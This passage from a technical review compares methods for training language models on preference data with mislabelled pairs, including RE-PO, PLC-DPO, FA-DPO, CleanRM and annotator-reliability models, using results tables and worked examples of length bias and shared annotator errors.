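| Starting reliability 0.75 | 31.1 |
| Starting reliability 0.55 | 31.4 |
| Step 0.001 | 30.9 |
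| Step 0.01 | 30.1 |
| Step 0.5 | 33.4 |
| Step 1 | 31.1 |

The seven alternatives average 31.3, which is 2.8 points above DPO and almost exactly the typical gain elsewhere. Some of them score below DPO on other measures. Without length control, the two smallest steps gave win rates of 27.8 and 27.2, against DPO's 28.6. On Arena-Hard, starting at 0.99 or 0.55 gave 12.3 and 11.8, against DPO's 12.4. Starting reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.55 are very different assumptions, yet they score about the same, and well below a starting reliability of 0.9. I would expect scores to fall more gradually around a real optimum, so part of the peak is probably luck.

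Cao and colleagues also write that they updated the reliability after the training epoch. They trained for only one epoch, so the reliability would have stayed at its starting value throughout training, and the step size would have had no effect. However, their printed algorithm updates the reliability after every batch.

Tuning can matter as much as the method. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who released the data that Cao and colleagues used, warn in *SimPO* that poorly tuned baselines may have made earlier comparisons misleading. They chose a learning rate separately for each loss, and their SimPO model scored 32.1 on Mistral. Cao and colleagues got 28.3 with SimPO and 30.4 with RE-PO added, even though the untrained model scored higher in their evaluation (21.1 against 17.1). Their DPO baseline was not weak, though, since it scored 28.5 against 26.8 for Meng and colleagues.

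Only the DPO rows isolate the effect of the weights. RE-PO needs a probability for each label, and gets it from any loss by the formula

p = σ(loss with the label reversed − loss with the label as recorded).

For DPO, the formula gives the Bradley–Terry probability. IPO's loss is (h − c)², where h is the difference between the two responses' log(π / π_ref) and c is a fixed target. The formula turns this into p = σ(4ch), and the loss −log p keeps falling as h grows, so it no longer pulls h toward c. RE-PO would therefore differ from IPO even if every weight were 1.

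### Reward models as annotators

Reward models, not humans, labelled the pairs behind the main results. Meng and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled five responses to each from the model they were about to train, and scored them with the reward model PairRM. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Another reward model, ArmoRM, scored the responses in the Llama 3 data that Cao and colleagues used.

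Cao and colleagues treat each of these datasets as having a single annotator, so estimating a separate reliability for each annotator contributes nothing to the results in the first table. The labels also come from a reward model, whose errors, unlike a person's misclicks, depend on the content of the responses and tend to recur on similar pairs. The win rates therefore show that it can help to discount a reward model's labels where the language model in training contradicts them, but they don't show that the method can find accidental human errors.

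The revised version adds a test on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 human annotators. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 30.2 to 32.9 on Mistral and from 36.3 to 40.4 on Llama 3. These gains are close to the typical ones above, and they are the RE-PO results most relevant to human preference data. The comparison is with plain DPO, so it doesn't show how much using separate reliabilities improves on using a single shared flip rate.

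### How PLC-DPO reverses labels

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) argue in *PLC-DPO* that down-weighting mislabelled pairs wastes information, because a label known to be wrong reveals which response is better. Their method assigns each pair probabilities of being clean, flipped or tied.

1. Standardise the margin: z = (m − running mean) / running standard deviation, using the margins of recent batches.
2. Give each state a score. With the default settings, the scores are log a + z/0.55 for clean, log b − z/0.55 for flipped and log c − |z|/1.15 for tied, where a, b and c are fixed starting preferences. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three weights that add up to 1.
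3. Average three losses with these weights: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped, and log(1 + e^|m|) for tied, which pushes the margin towards zero.
4. Mix the result with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixture leans further towards the corrected loss the more one state dominates, up to 85%, and after a warm-up on plain DPO.

The clean and flipped losses combine to give a pull of "clean weight minus p", the same form as in the flip mixture. But here the clean weight doesn't come from the model's own probability, so it can be smaller than p, which makes the pull negative.

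The next table shows the difference for a training run whose margins average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The flip mixture assumes a flip rate of 10%. Cho and colleagues don't list the starting preferences among their settings, so the last column assumes 0.8 for clean and 0.1 for each of the others.

| Margin | Pull under DPO | Under the flip mixture | Under PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
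| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.21 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.12 |

At a margin of −0.5, the flip mixture still trains toward the label but gives it slightly less weight, because the disagreement is mild. PLC-DPO trains against the label, because the margin is two standard deviations below average. If the label is flipped, reversing it helps PLC-DPO, while the flip mixture keeps learning the error. If the label is correct and the model has not yet learned this sort of pair, reducing the weight slows learning, but reversing the label teaches the model the wrong answer.

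Measuring margins relative to their average works at any scale, but some pairs always lie far below average. With the settings in the table and normally distributed margins, the flipped state would outweigh the clean state for 28% of pairs even if every label were correct. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of labels, the flipped state led for 26% of pairs, and when they flipped 30%, it led for 50%. They describe the weights as a guide to training, not an audit of the data.

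The tied state has a related problem. Its score peaks where the margin equals the running average, but two equally good responses should have a margin near zero. Once the average has risen, an evenly matched pair looks partly flipped. Cho and colleagues tested a trained model on data in which 30% of the pairs had responses with equal ratings. The average tied weight was 0.094 for these pairs and 0.084 for the rest. The flipped weight differed more, at 0.194 for the equally rated pairs and 0.127 for the rest.

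### The comparison over 57 settings

Cho and colleagues trained models with six methods and compared each with a DPO model trained on the same data, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to judge the answers. There were 57 settings, each a combination of a training dataset, a model and a benchmark. The table gives average win rates for four of the methods, with the number of settings in brackets. A win rate of 50 means parity with DPO. ROPO combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering of suspect pairs.

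| Method | UltraFeedback (21) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

The rDPO row should be read with some caution because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on length regularisation for this baseline. That paper's method has almost the same abbreviation as the unbiased correction described in the previous section.

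PLC-DPO's lead comes entirely from two of the datasets. On Nectar and ORPO-mix it is level with DPO, which suggests that reversing labels does little damage there. On HH-Golden it beats DPO by 24 points, but correcting flipped labels can hardly explain a gain of that size. HH-Golden's makers replaced the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with better ones, so few of its labels should be wrong.

The 57 settings do not include the original HH-RLHF dataset, with its human labels. In a separate run on that dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO scored 56.5 and RE-PO scored 46.7.

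PLC-DPO does much better than DPO when the data contain many randomly flipped labels. The next table compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same flipped labels, with results averaged over three benchmarks.

| Method | Nectar, no added flips | Nectar, 30% flipped | ORPO-mix, no added flips | ORPO-mix, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 68.7 |
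| RE-PO | 46.0 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.8 |

In another test, Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels for Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared the results with DPO trained on unflipped labels. On the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO scored 61.9, ROPO 56.9 and RE-PO 38.8. Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so each score has a standard error of more than five points. RE-PO's weak results are still surprising, because its model assumes exactly this kind of noise, with labels flipped at random at a constant rate.

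Removing parts of PLC-DPO gives the most direct comparison of muting with reversing. The averages below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on four benchmarks.

| Variant | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| Without the tied state | 57.6 |
| Down-weighting only | 53.4 |
| Without the flipped state | 51.6 |
| Without warm-up and confidence-based mixing | 48.9 |

Reversal accounts for most of the gain, and the tied state for little of it. RE-PO averages 53.9 on the same four benchmarks, almost the same as down-weighting alone, so the two experiments show similar effects of down-weighting on this model. But Cho and colleagues picked these four benchmarks because the trend was clearest on them. Over all seven, PLC-DPO averages 54.2 for this model and RE-PO 53.4. The advantage of reversal is much larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where PLC-DPO averages 63.3 and RE-PO 44.0.

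### Why the two papers disagree about RE-PO

Part of the disagreement arises because Cao and colleagues measure win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, while Cho and colleagues measure them against DPO itself. If Bradley–Terry holds between models, a rise from 40.8% to 44.1% against GPT-4 Turbo corresponds to beating DPO 53% of the time, and the rise from 28.5% to 35.5% corresponds to beating it 58% of the time. Using the average of the seven alternative settings lowers the second figure to 53% as well. On UltraFeedback, Cho and colleagues report win rates for RE-PO of 51.2% with Llama 3 and 48.9% with Mistral, so the gap left to explain is perhaps two to four points.

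Chance could produce much of that. Cho and colleagues retrained DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with their reference DPO model. The averages were 47.6, 46.9 and 41.3 on three benchmarks, so a score of 49.2 is no evidence that RE-PO is worse than DPO.

The judges also differ. Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudge some of the Qwen2.5-7B answers, and PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna fell from 76.9 to 61.3. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate was 56.8 with Claude on 200 prompts and 61.4 with the reward model on the full set. PLC-DPO still came first, but its lead over DPO shrank. This check did not include RE-PO.

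The models and data also differed. Cao and colleagues trained all the parameters of extensively instruction-tuned models, using responses those models had written. Cho and colleagues trained a small set of parameters added to more lightly tuned models, using existing responses and mostly one shared configuration for all methods. Each team also chose its own method's settings partly based on the benchmarks it reports. PLC-DPO seems less sensitive to this choice, since all 24 variations Cho and colleagues tried on one model beat DPO, with scores from 52.9 to 64.4.

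Small margins might be another cause. RE-PO's weights depend on the absolute size of the margins, so if the margins stay near zero, RE-PO does no more than label smoothing. The two methods did score similarly on Qwen2.5-7B, at 44.0 and 45.5 over seven benchmarks. But RE-PO scored five to seven points higher than label smoothing on the two smaller models, so small margins can't be the whole explanation.

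### Win rates as evidence about wrong labels

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers. It can rise because a method found wrong labels, but also because the method trained less hard on difficult pairs, changed answer length or moved the model towards the judge's preferences. The last explanation may apply to PLC-DPO. The Skywork reward model's preference differed from the label on 22.9% of 8,000 unaltered pairs, and these pairs tended to have high flipped weights. Training against those labels moves the model towards the preferences of Skywork, which was also the judge for the win rates.

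Researchers can test this more directly by flipping some labels themselves, because they then know which pairs they flipped. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flipped weight than a randomly chosen unaltered pair. Guessing gives 0.5. At a flip rate of 20%, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.73 in one experiment and 0.49 in another, which they describe as corrupting "hard" pairs. In the second experiment, a flip rate of 5% gave 0.29, which is worse than guessing. A possible reason is that the model's predictions already contradicted the original labels of many hard pairs, so flipping those labels made them match the predictions.

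Even the better result includes many mistaken reversals. The average flipped weight was 0.47 for the added flips and 0.20 for the other pairs. Since the other pairs were four times as numerous, they received about five eighths of the flipped weight. Some of them may already have had wrong labels, but UltraFeedback has no verified labels with which to count them.

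## Errors that depend on the pair being judged

In most experiments so far, researchers flipped labels at random, with the same probability for every pair. Random flips leave the correct labels in the majority, so the wrong ones can stand out. Errors that depend on a pair's content can put the wrong labels in the majority.

### Leaning towards a position, a length or a style

In ordinary classification, errors are asymmetric if one class is mislabelled more often than the other. For example, a factory inspector might pass faulty parts more often than they reject sound ones. Preference pairs have no fixed classes, because it is arbitrary which response is called A and which B. Their errors can be asymmetric only with respect to a property that differs between the responses, such as which one the annotator saw first, which is longer or which uses bullet points.

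Position bias is the easiest of these errors to deal with because position is unrelated to quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models as judges, presents each pair in both orders. When judging overall quality, the models chose whichever response came first in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4%. They favoured the first position on every criterion and in every language. If the data collector shuffles the order, the better response comes first as often as second, and the bias acts much like random error.

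Showing the same pair in both orders also lets us measure the lean. If a response wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the margins are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the margin without the lean, and half their difference, 0.49, is the lean.

Length is a property of the response, so it can't be shuffled the way presentation order can. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the responses were equally good, 68.7% is equivalent to adding 0.79 to the longer one's margin, and 79.4% to adding 1.35. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which human annotators also tended to choose the longer response. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the medical answers that won comparisons were systematically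 longer, often without being better on safety.

Preferring a longer answer is not always a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that thorough answers with supporting evidence tend to be longer, and that some users ask for detail. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, tried to separate length from quality with 300 extra comparisons. The researchers regenerated the weaker answer in each pair to reverse which answer was longer, then asked returning annotators to judge again. The paper still warns against reading the resulting estimates as pure length bias, since a better legal answer may need more words. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods that made rewards depend less on length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

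### A shared taste for length

Suppose the longer of two answers is slightly worse, with a true margin of −1. Careful judges would choose it 27% of the time. But the annotators all prefer longer answers, which adds 2 to its margin, so they choose it 73% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of their labels learns a margin of +1.

At an assumed flip rate of 10%, the flip mixture gives a weight of 0.96 to labels that favour the longer answer and 0.77 to labels that favour the shorter one, so it gives less weight to the labels that most careful judges would agree with. The correction also makes the score worse. Bradley–Terry gives the longer answer a margin of 1.00, while the flip mixture gives it 1.32 because it treats some of the labels favouring the shorter answer as flips.

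The table extends the example to other pairs, using the margins that Bradley–Terry learns.

| True margin of the longer answer | Careful judges who choose it | Annotators who choose it | Weight of a label for the longer answer | Weight of a label for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 27% | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
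| 3 | 95% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The preference for longer answers reverses the ranking only when the longer answer is worse by less than 2, but it distorts the weights over a wider range. When the two answers are equally good, for example, neither choice is a mistake, yet a label favouring the shorter answer loses almost half its weight.

Estimating the flip rate instead of assuming it would not help. The annotators' labels exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model whose scores include a bonus for length, so given enough data, EM would estimate a flip rate of zero. The real rate on the pair with a true margin of −1 is 46%. Out of 100 careful judgements, 73 would favour the shorter answer, but only 27 of the annotators' labels do, so their preference for length must reverse 46 judgements.

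Which labels are down-weighted depends on how many annotators share the taste for longer answers. If fewer than half did and the rest judged carefully, most labels on this pair would still favour the shorter answer, and the model would tend to down-weight the wrong labels. Once more than half share it, the correct labels are in the minority and tend to be down-weighted instead. Reinforcement learning can then make the problem worse, since a language model can raise its reward by writing more. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

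### What the labels alone cannot reveal

As an earlier section showed, the labels on a single pair cannot separate flips from real disagreement. If 70% of them favour one response and the flip rate is e, the share of careful judges who prefer that response is

p = (0.70 − e) / (1 − 2e).

That is 70% with no flips, 90% with 25% flips and 100% with 30% flips.

Comparing pairs can reveal the flip rate when it is the same for every pair, but not when each pair can have its own. An analyst could then pick almost any set of flip rates, solve the equation for each pair and get true preferences that fit the data perfectly. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) states more generally that, without some constraint, error rates that vary with the input are unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of data can determine them.

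As long as flips are equally likely in both directions and e stays below one half, only the strength of the preference is in doubt. The response with more labels is still the better one. A lean removes even this assurance. Let ν be the probability that a judgement for the shorter answer becomes a label for the longer one, and μ the probability of the reverse. The share of labels that favour the longer answer is then

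q = (1 − μ − ν)p + ν.

In the length example, μ is 0, ν is 0.63 and p is 0.27, which gives the observed 73%. Someone who knew these rates would want more than 82% of the labels to favour the longer answer before calling it better.

Overestimating the flip rate can exaggerate preferences on pairs where careful judges disagree. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a loss equal to the flip mixture's loss plus a constant, and treat the flip rate as a setting to tune. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that every true preference is certain, so careful judges never disagree. Under that assumption, the right margin is always as large as possible, and an overestimated flip rate leads to the same margin. If careful judges split 70 to 30 and nobody flips a label, assuming 25% flips would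 turn the 70% into 90%, and assuming 30% or more would push the margin up without limit.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

For a constant flip rate, near-certain pairs are enough, but the analyst must know which pairs these are without relying on the labels.

When error rates vary, researchers restrict what can cause the errors. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists assumptions from earlier work, including an upper bound on the error rates and errors that depend on parts of the input. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides the input into a component that determines the correct label and one that contributes to errors, and proves that the error rates are identifiable if the analyst can recover the second component. Position easily meets this condition, but length probably does not, because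 it can affect both answer quality and the annotator's mistakes.

Another approach assumes that most labels are right. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every label its own reliability, which amounts to a flip mixture with a separate flip rate for each pair. This adds one unknown per label, so they use a penalty that keeps each reliability at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. If the contradiction is strong enough, the reliability falls to 0 and training reverses the label.

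They also calculate how well flips can be detected from a single label. If the true margins are known and half of the labels are flipped, the best possible test still misclassifies a share 1/(1 + e^|m|) of the labels, where m is the true margin. That is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 0.7% at 5. Finding every flip among n pairs takes margins of about log n, or 11 for a dataset of 60,000 pairs, and very few real comparisons have margins that large.

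Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the flipped labels on sufficiently clear pairs, even when the flips depend on content. The proof assumes a linear model whose starting fit, from ordinary DPO, already points in the right direction. The starting point matters because reversing every label and every reliability together leaves the fit unchanged, so nothing else determines whether the method reaches the right solution or its opposite. A shared preference for longer responses biases the starting fit, and in the example above the method could reverse the correct labels.

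### Predicting flips from features of the pair

FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues built on their two-stage model of judging and flipping, lets the flip rate vary but ties it to a few measurable features. It is a logistic regression on six quantities:

- the average length of the two responses, and the absolute difference between their lengths
- the average log-probability that the language model gives them, and the absolute difference (a measure of perplexity, or how surprising the text is to the model)
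- their average implicit reward, and the absolute difference.

The idea is that long or convoluted responses are harder to judge. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the flip-rate model and the language model.

All six of FA-DPO's features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. That suits errors caused by fatigue or confusion, but it prevents FA-DPO from representing a bias toward one kind of response, such as longer ones. For example, the absolute difference in length shows how much the lengths differ, but not which response is longer. If labels flip at the same rate in both directions, an even split stays even, so no flip rate could turn the 50% in the table above into 88%.

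Two theorems support the method. The first is that FA-DPO on flipped data has the same optimum as ordinary training on clean data if every pair's true flip rate is known and none is exactly one half. The second is that gradient descent finds the correct flip-rate model if the model's preference probabilities are already correct, no pair is evenly split, and the features are not redundant. Each theorem assumes what the other is meant to provide, so neither covers the actual algorithm, which learns both at once.

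To test the method, Xu and colleagues set up a random logistic model on such features and adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8. They then flipped the labels of exactly those pairs, so a pair's features determined whether its label was wrong. To make the task harder, they let FA-DPO use only the length features when learning these flips.

The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with test labels that had no added flips. The second row gives the calculated score for DPO if it learned the flipped labels as thoroughly as the others.

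| | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| DPO if it fully learned the flips | 68.2 | 64.6 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Best competing method | 70.8 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

DPO's results are slightly below the calculated ones. On HH-Golden at 40% flips, DPO scored 58.6, compared with a calculated 59.8. DPO seems to have learned the errors as if they were a rule. The competing robust methods, which include ROPO, label smoothing and rDPO but not the flip mixture with a constant rate, did little better.

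FA-DPO avoids this because its estimated flip rate can exceed one half for some kinds of pair, and it then trains against their labels. It was less accurate with 10% flips than with 40%, perhaps because a rare pattern is harder to detect. It also depends on a good starting point, which the warm-up provides. On HH-Golden with 20% flips, its accuracy was 96.8 to 98.6 with the warm-up and 77.0 to 85.0 without it, the latter about as good as DPO's 83.5.

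Results on unaltered data are better evidence about real errors. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO had an accuracy of 73.1, against 70.8 for ROPO, the next-best method, but its win rate was no better than DPO's (66.9 against 67.0). The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. If that source favours long answers, a model that learns to favour them will score higher.

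### Dropping labels that similar responses contradict

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, does without an explicit flip rate. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of points to another. Its data are single responses that carry the label "good" or "bad", not pairs. Training repeats these steps:

1. Convert each prompt and response into a vector with a frozen language model.
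2. Compute the reward model's current prediction for each response.
3. Set the cost of matching label i to prediction j as the squared distance between the two texts' vectors plus the loss for predicting j when the label is i.
4. Find the cheapest matching that covers only a fixed share of the labels.
5. Update the reward model on the matched labels and ignore the rest.

The method removes a label when the predictions for its own text and for similar texts all contradict it. It resembles the trimming described earlier, but also uses the predictions for similar texts.

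The share to keep is one minus the dataset's estimated noise. Pan and colleagues based that estimate on the share of examples Cleanlab flagged in each dataset, as given at the start. For HH-RLHF, Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples, or 39%.

HH-RLHF has about 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the reported count, so the researchers seem to have split each pair into a "good" chosen response and a "bad" rejected one. But a chosen response can be poor if the alternative was worse. A tool that evaluates responses one at a time will flag many such labels even though the original comparisons were right, which probably accounts for part of the 39% estimate. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings for individual responses, so they avoid this problem, and their estimates are all below 7%.

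Wang and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are usually noisy. A shared bias could also make the true rate higher or lower than the share that Cleanlab flags. A classifier trained on labels that favour longer responses will also favour them, so it will miss many of the wrong labels and flag correct ones.

Pan and colleagues motivate SelectiveRM with errors that depend on content, but the flip rates they list for their experiments depend only on whether the true label is good or bad. In the main test, both rates were 20%. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, while the best of 15 other methods for noisy labels reached 0.066. A version that dropped high-cost labels without comparing texts reached 0.065, so the text comparison helped little there. It helped more on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the error was 0.089 without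 any correction, 0.062 without the text comparison and 0.057 with it.

SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar texts more than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail if an adversary made the errors imitate a genuine pattern. A preference for longer responses shared by annotators has the same effect without an adversary, because it pushes the labels of similar long responses in the same direction.

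### A few trusted labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of clean labels, for example from an expert audit, because flip rates that vary with content generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone. The data are again single responses, but each now has two error rates, the probability μ that a good response is labelled "bad" and the probability ν that a bad one is labelled "good".

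If the label is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the method estimates the true label as

(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.3, a "good" label becomes 1.4 and a "bad" label becomes −0.6. Neither value is a possible label, but on average they equal the true label. A truly good response gets a "good" label 80% of the time, so its average is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. For a truly bad response, the average is 0.

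A small network predicts μ and ν for each response. It is trained to make the estimated labels match the clean ones among similar texts, with optimal transport used to measure the match. The reward model is then trained on a corrected loss whose average over the random label errors equals the clean loss. If μ and ν equal the same constant, this correction reduces to the one in rDPO.

In the experiments, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with probabilities that depended on the score a model trained on clean data gave the response. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

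| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM (no clean labels) | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef (best competitor with clean labels) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one constant error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM with error rates inside the logarithm | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

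The method lost most of its advantage when it was forced to use a single constant rate, which is good evidence that varying rates are worth estimating when errors do vary. The variant in the fifth row, which replaces the corrected loss with a loss of the flip mixture's type, did worse on all three datasets. This counts against the flip mixture, at least for single responses and flips of this kind. Clean labels mattered less than the argument about identification might suggest, since SelectiveRM used none and nearly matched TrainRef.

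The proof that CleanRM recovers the true error rates requires strong assumptions. The sum of μ and ν must be below 1, the estimated labels must converge to the clean ones for similar texts, and every neighbourhood of texts must include both good and bad responses. When only 5% of the data has clean labels and the prompts vary widely, many neighbourhoods will have no clean labels. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work.

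Testing for one suspected bias takes far fewer trusted labels than estimating an error rate for every kind of content. In the length example, careful judges choose the longer answer 27% of the time, while the annotators choose it 73% of the time. With 50 trusted labels on pairs of this kind, the standard error is about six percentage points, small enough to tell the two rates apart. Estimating a separate rate for each of a hundred topics would take thousands of trusted labels. In either case, the trusted judges must not share the annotators' bias.

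### Errors on close pairs

People also make more mistakes when two options are hard to tell apart. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied such errors with simulated robots, whose true rewards are known. A scripted teacher compared pairs of short movement sequences, and the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of its labels according to various rules. They trained the reward models with RIME, a method designed for random flips. RIME keeps labels close to the model's predictions and reverses some that contradict them.

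The table gives the average final return, for which higher is better, over five runs.

| Which pairs they flipped | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 30% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 473 | 848 | 363 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 381 | 777 | 517 |
| Pairs that the reward model scored almost equally | 550 | 182 | 918 | 498 |
| Pairs chosen by both criteria | 562 | 295 | 762 | 369 |

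Standard deviations are often above 100, so most of the differences at 10% could be chance. At 30%, flipping the pairs that the model scored almost equally did far more damage than random flips on HalfCheetah, but less on Walker. Any weight based on the margin barely distinguishes these flips from correct labels, because both possible labels get almost the same weight when the margin is close to zero.

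Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove noise. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, a third robot. They present this as a sign that explicit denoising often fails. But a method no better than its three rivals would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did badly on HalfCheetah and better than average on the other two.

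Errors on close pairs can also be fairly harmless. In a separate test, a small vision-language model supplied the preference labels for CartPole, a task of keeping a pole upright, and 46% of its labels were wrong. The final return was −201, compared with −2,237 when the researchers flipped the same share of labels at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, so the learned reward still penalised a falling pole.

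## Errors that annotators share, and disagreement that is not error

One way to check a preference label is to see whether other annotators gave the same one. Agreement is good evidence that the label is correct if annotators make mistakes independently, but much weaker evidence if they all misread the same instruction. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because an annotator who contradicts the others may have made a mistake or may have different preferences.

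### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their model gives every item a hidden true class and every annotator a confusion matrix, which lists how often that annotator reports each class when a given class is true. They fit the model with EM.

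1. For each item and each possible class, multiply the class's share of the items by the probability of every annotator's report if that class were true. Rescale the products so that they sum to 1.
2. Re-estimate the class shares and the confusion matrices, counting each item towards every class in proportion to the result of step 1.

The multiplication in step 1 assumes that, given the true class, one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely.

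Votes can test the assumption that annotators' errors are independent only if enough annotators label each item. With two classes and three annotators, there are eight patterns of votes, so the data supply seven independent frequencies. The model has seven parameters (one class share and two error rates per annotator), so it can often reproduce the frequencies exactly even if the errors are not independent. With only two annotators, the model has more parameters than the data can determine. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies this error model to two language models that classify code comments, and relies on 400 human annotations to choose suitable starting values for EM.

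Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the idea to pairwise choices. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives annotator k a reliability R_k, and the recorded label then has the probability

R_k p + (1 − R_k)(1 − p),

where p is its Bradley–Terry probability. This is the flip mixture with a separate flip rate, 1 − R_k, for each annotator. RE-PO uses the same formula with a language model supplying p. As before, a label has no influence at a flip rate of one half and counts backwards above that. Chen and colleagues intend the reversal for annotators who are malicious or have misunderstood the criteria.

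Crowd-BT multiplies the probabilities of all the labels, so it assumes even more independence than Dawid–Skene. In Dawid–Skene, labels on the same item at least depend on a shared true class, while Crowd-BT treats ten labels on one pair as ten separate draws that have only the scores in common.

Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity as the method of Luo and colleagues, since reversing every score and every reliability together leaves the fit unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore start with R = 1 for everyone, assuming that most annotators are good. If that is doubtful, they suggest using pairs with known answers. Without an expert to supply the answers, they would accept a pair as known if more than ten annotators had ranked it and at least 90% agreed, but that rule would also accept a misreading that nearly everyone shares.

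### What a four-to-one vote is worth

Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time, and four choose response A while one chooses B. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, and the annotators' errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the response chosen by 4. The odds for A are then 4⁴/4, or 64 to 1, giving 98% confidence in A. But if the four share one reading of the guidelines, and that reading is right 80% of the time, their votes count as only one. The odds are then 4/4, giving 50% confidence.

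Even a small amount of shared judgement causes much of the loss of confidence. If the four annotators follow a common reading on only 10% of pairs and judge independently on the rest, confidence in the same vote falls to 84%. Four independent mistakes on one pair are rare (0.2⁴, or 0.16%), so when all four are wrong, the cause is nearly always a shared mistake.

Estimating reliabilities from the same votes makes the overconfidence worse. If all five annotators are right 80% of the time but the four always vote together, the Dawid–Skene model fits best with a reliability of 100% for each of the four and 68% for the fifth, which is how often the fifth agrees with them (0.8² + 0.2²). The estimated confidence in a four-to-one vote is then 100%, when it should be 50%.

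### How much error annotators share

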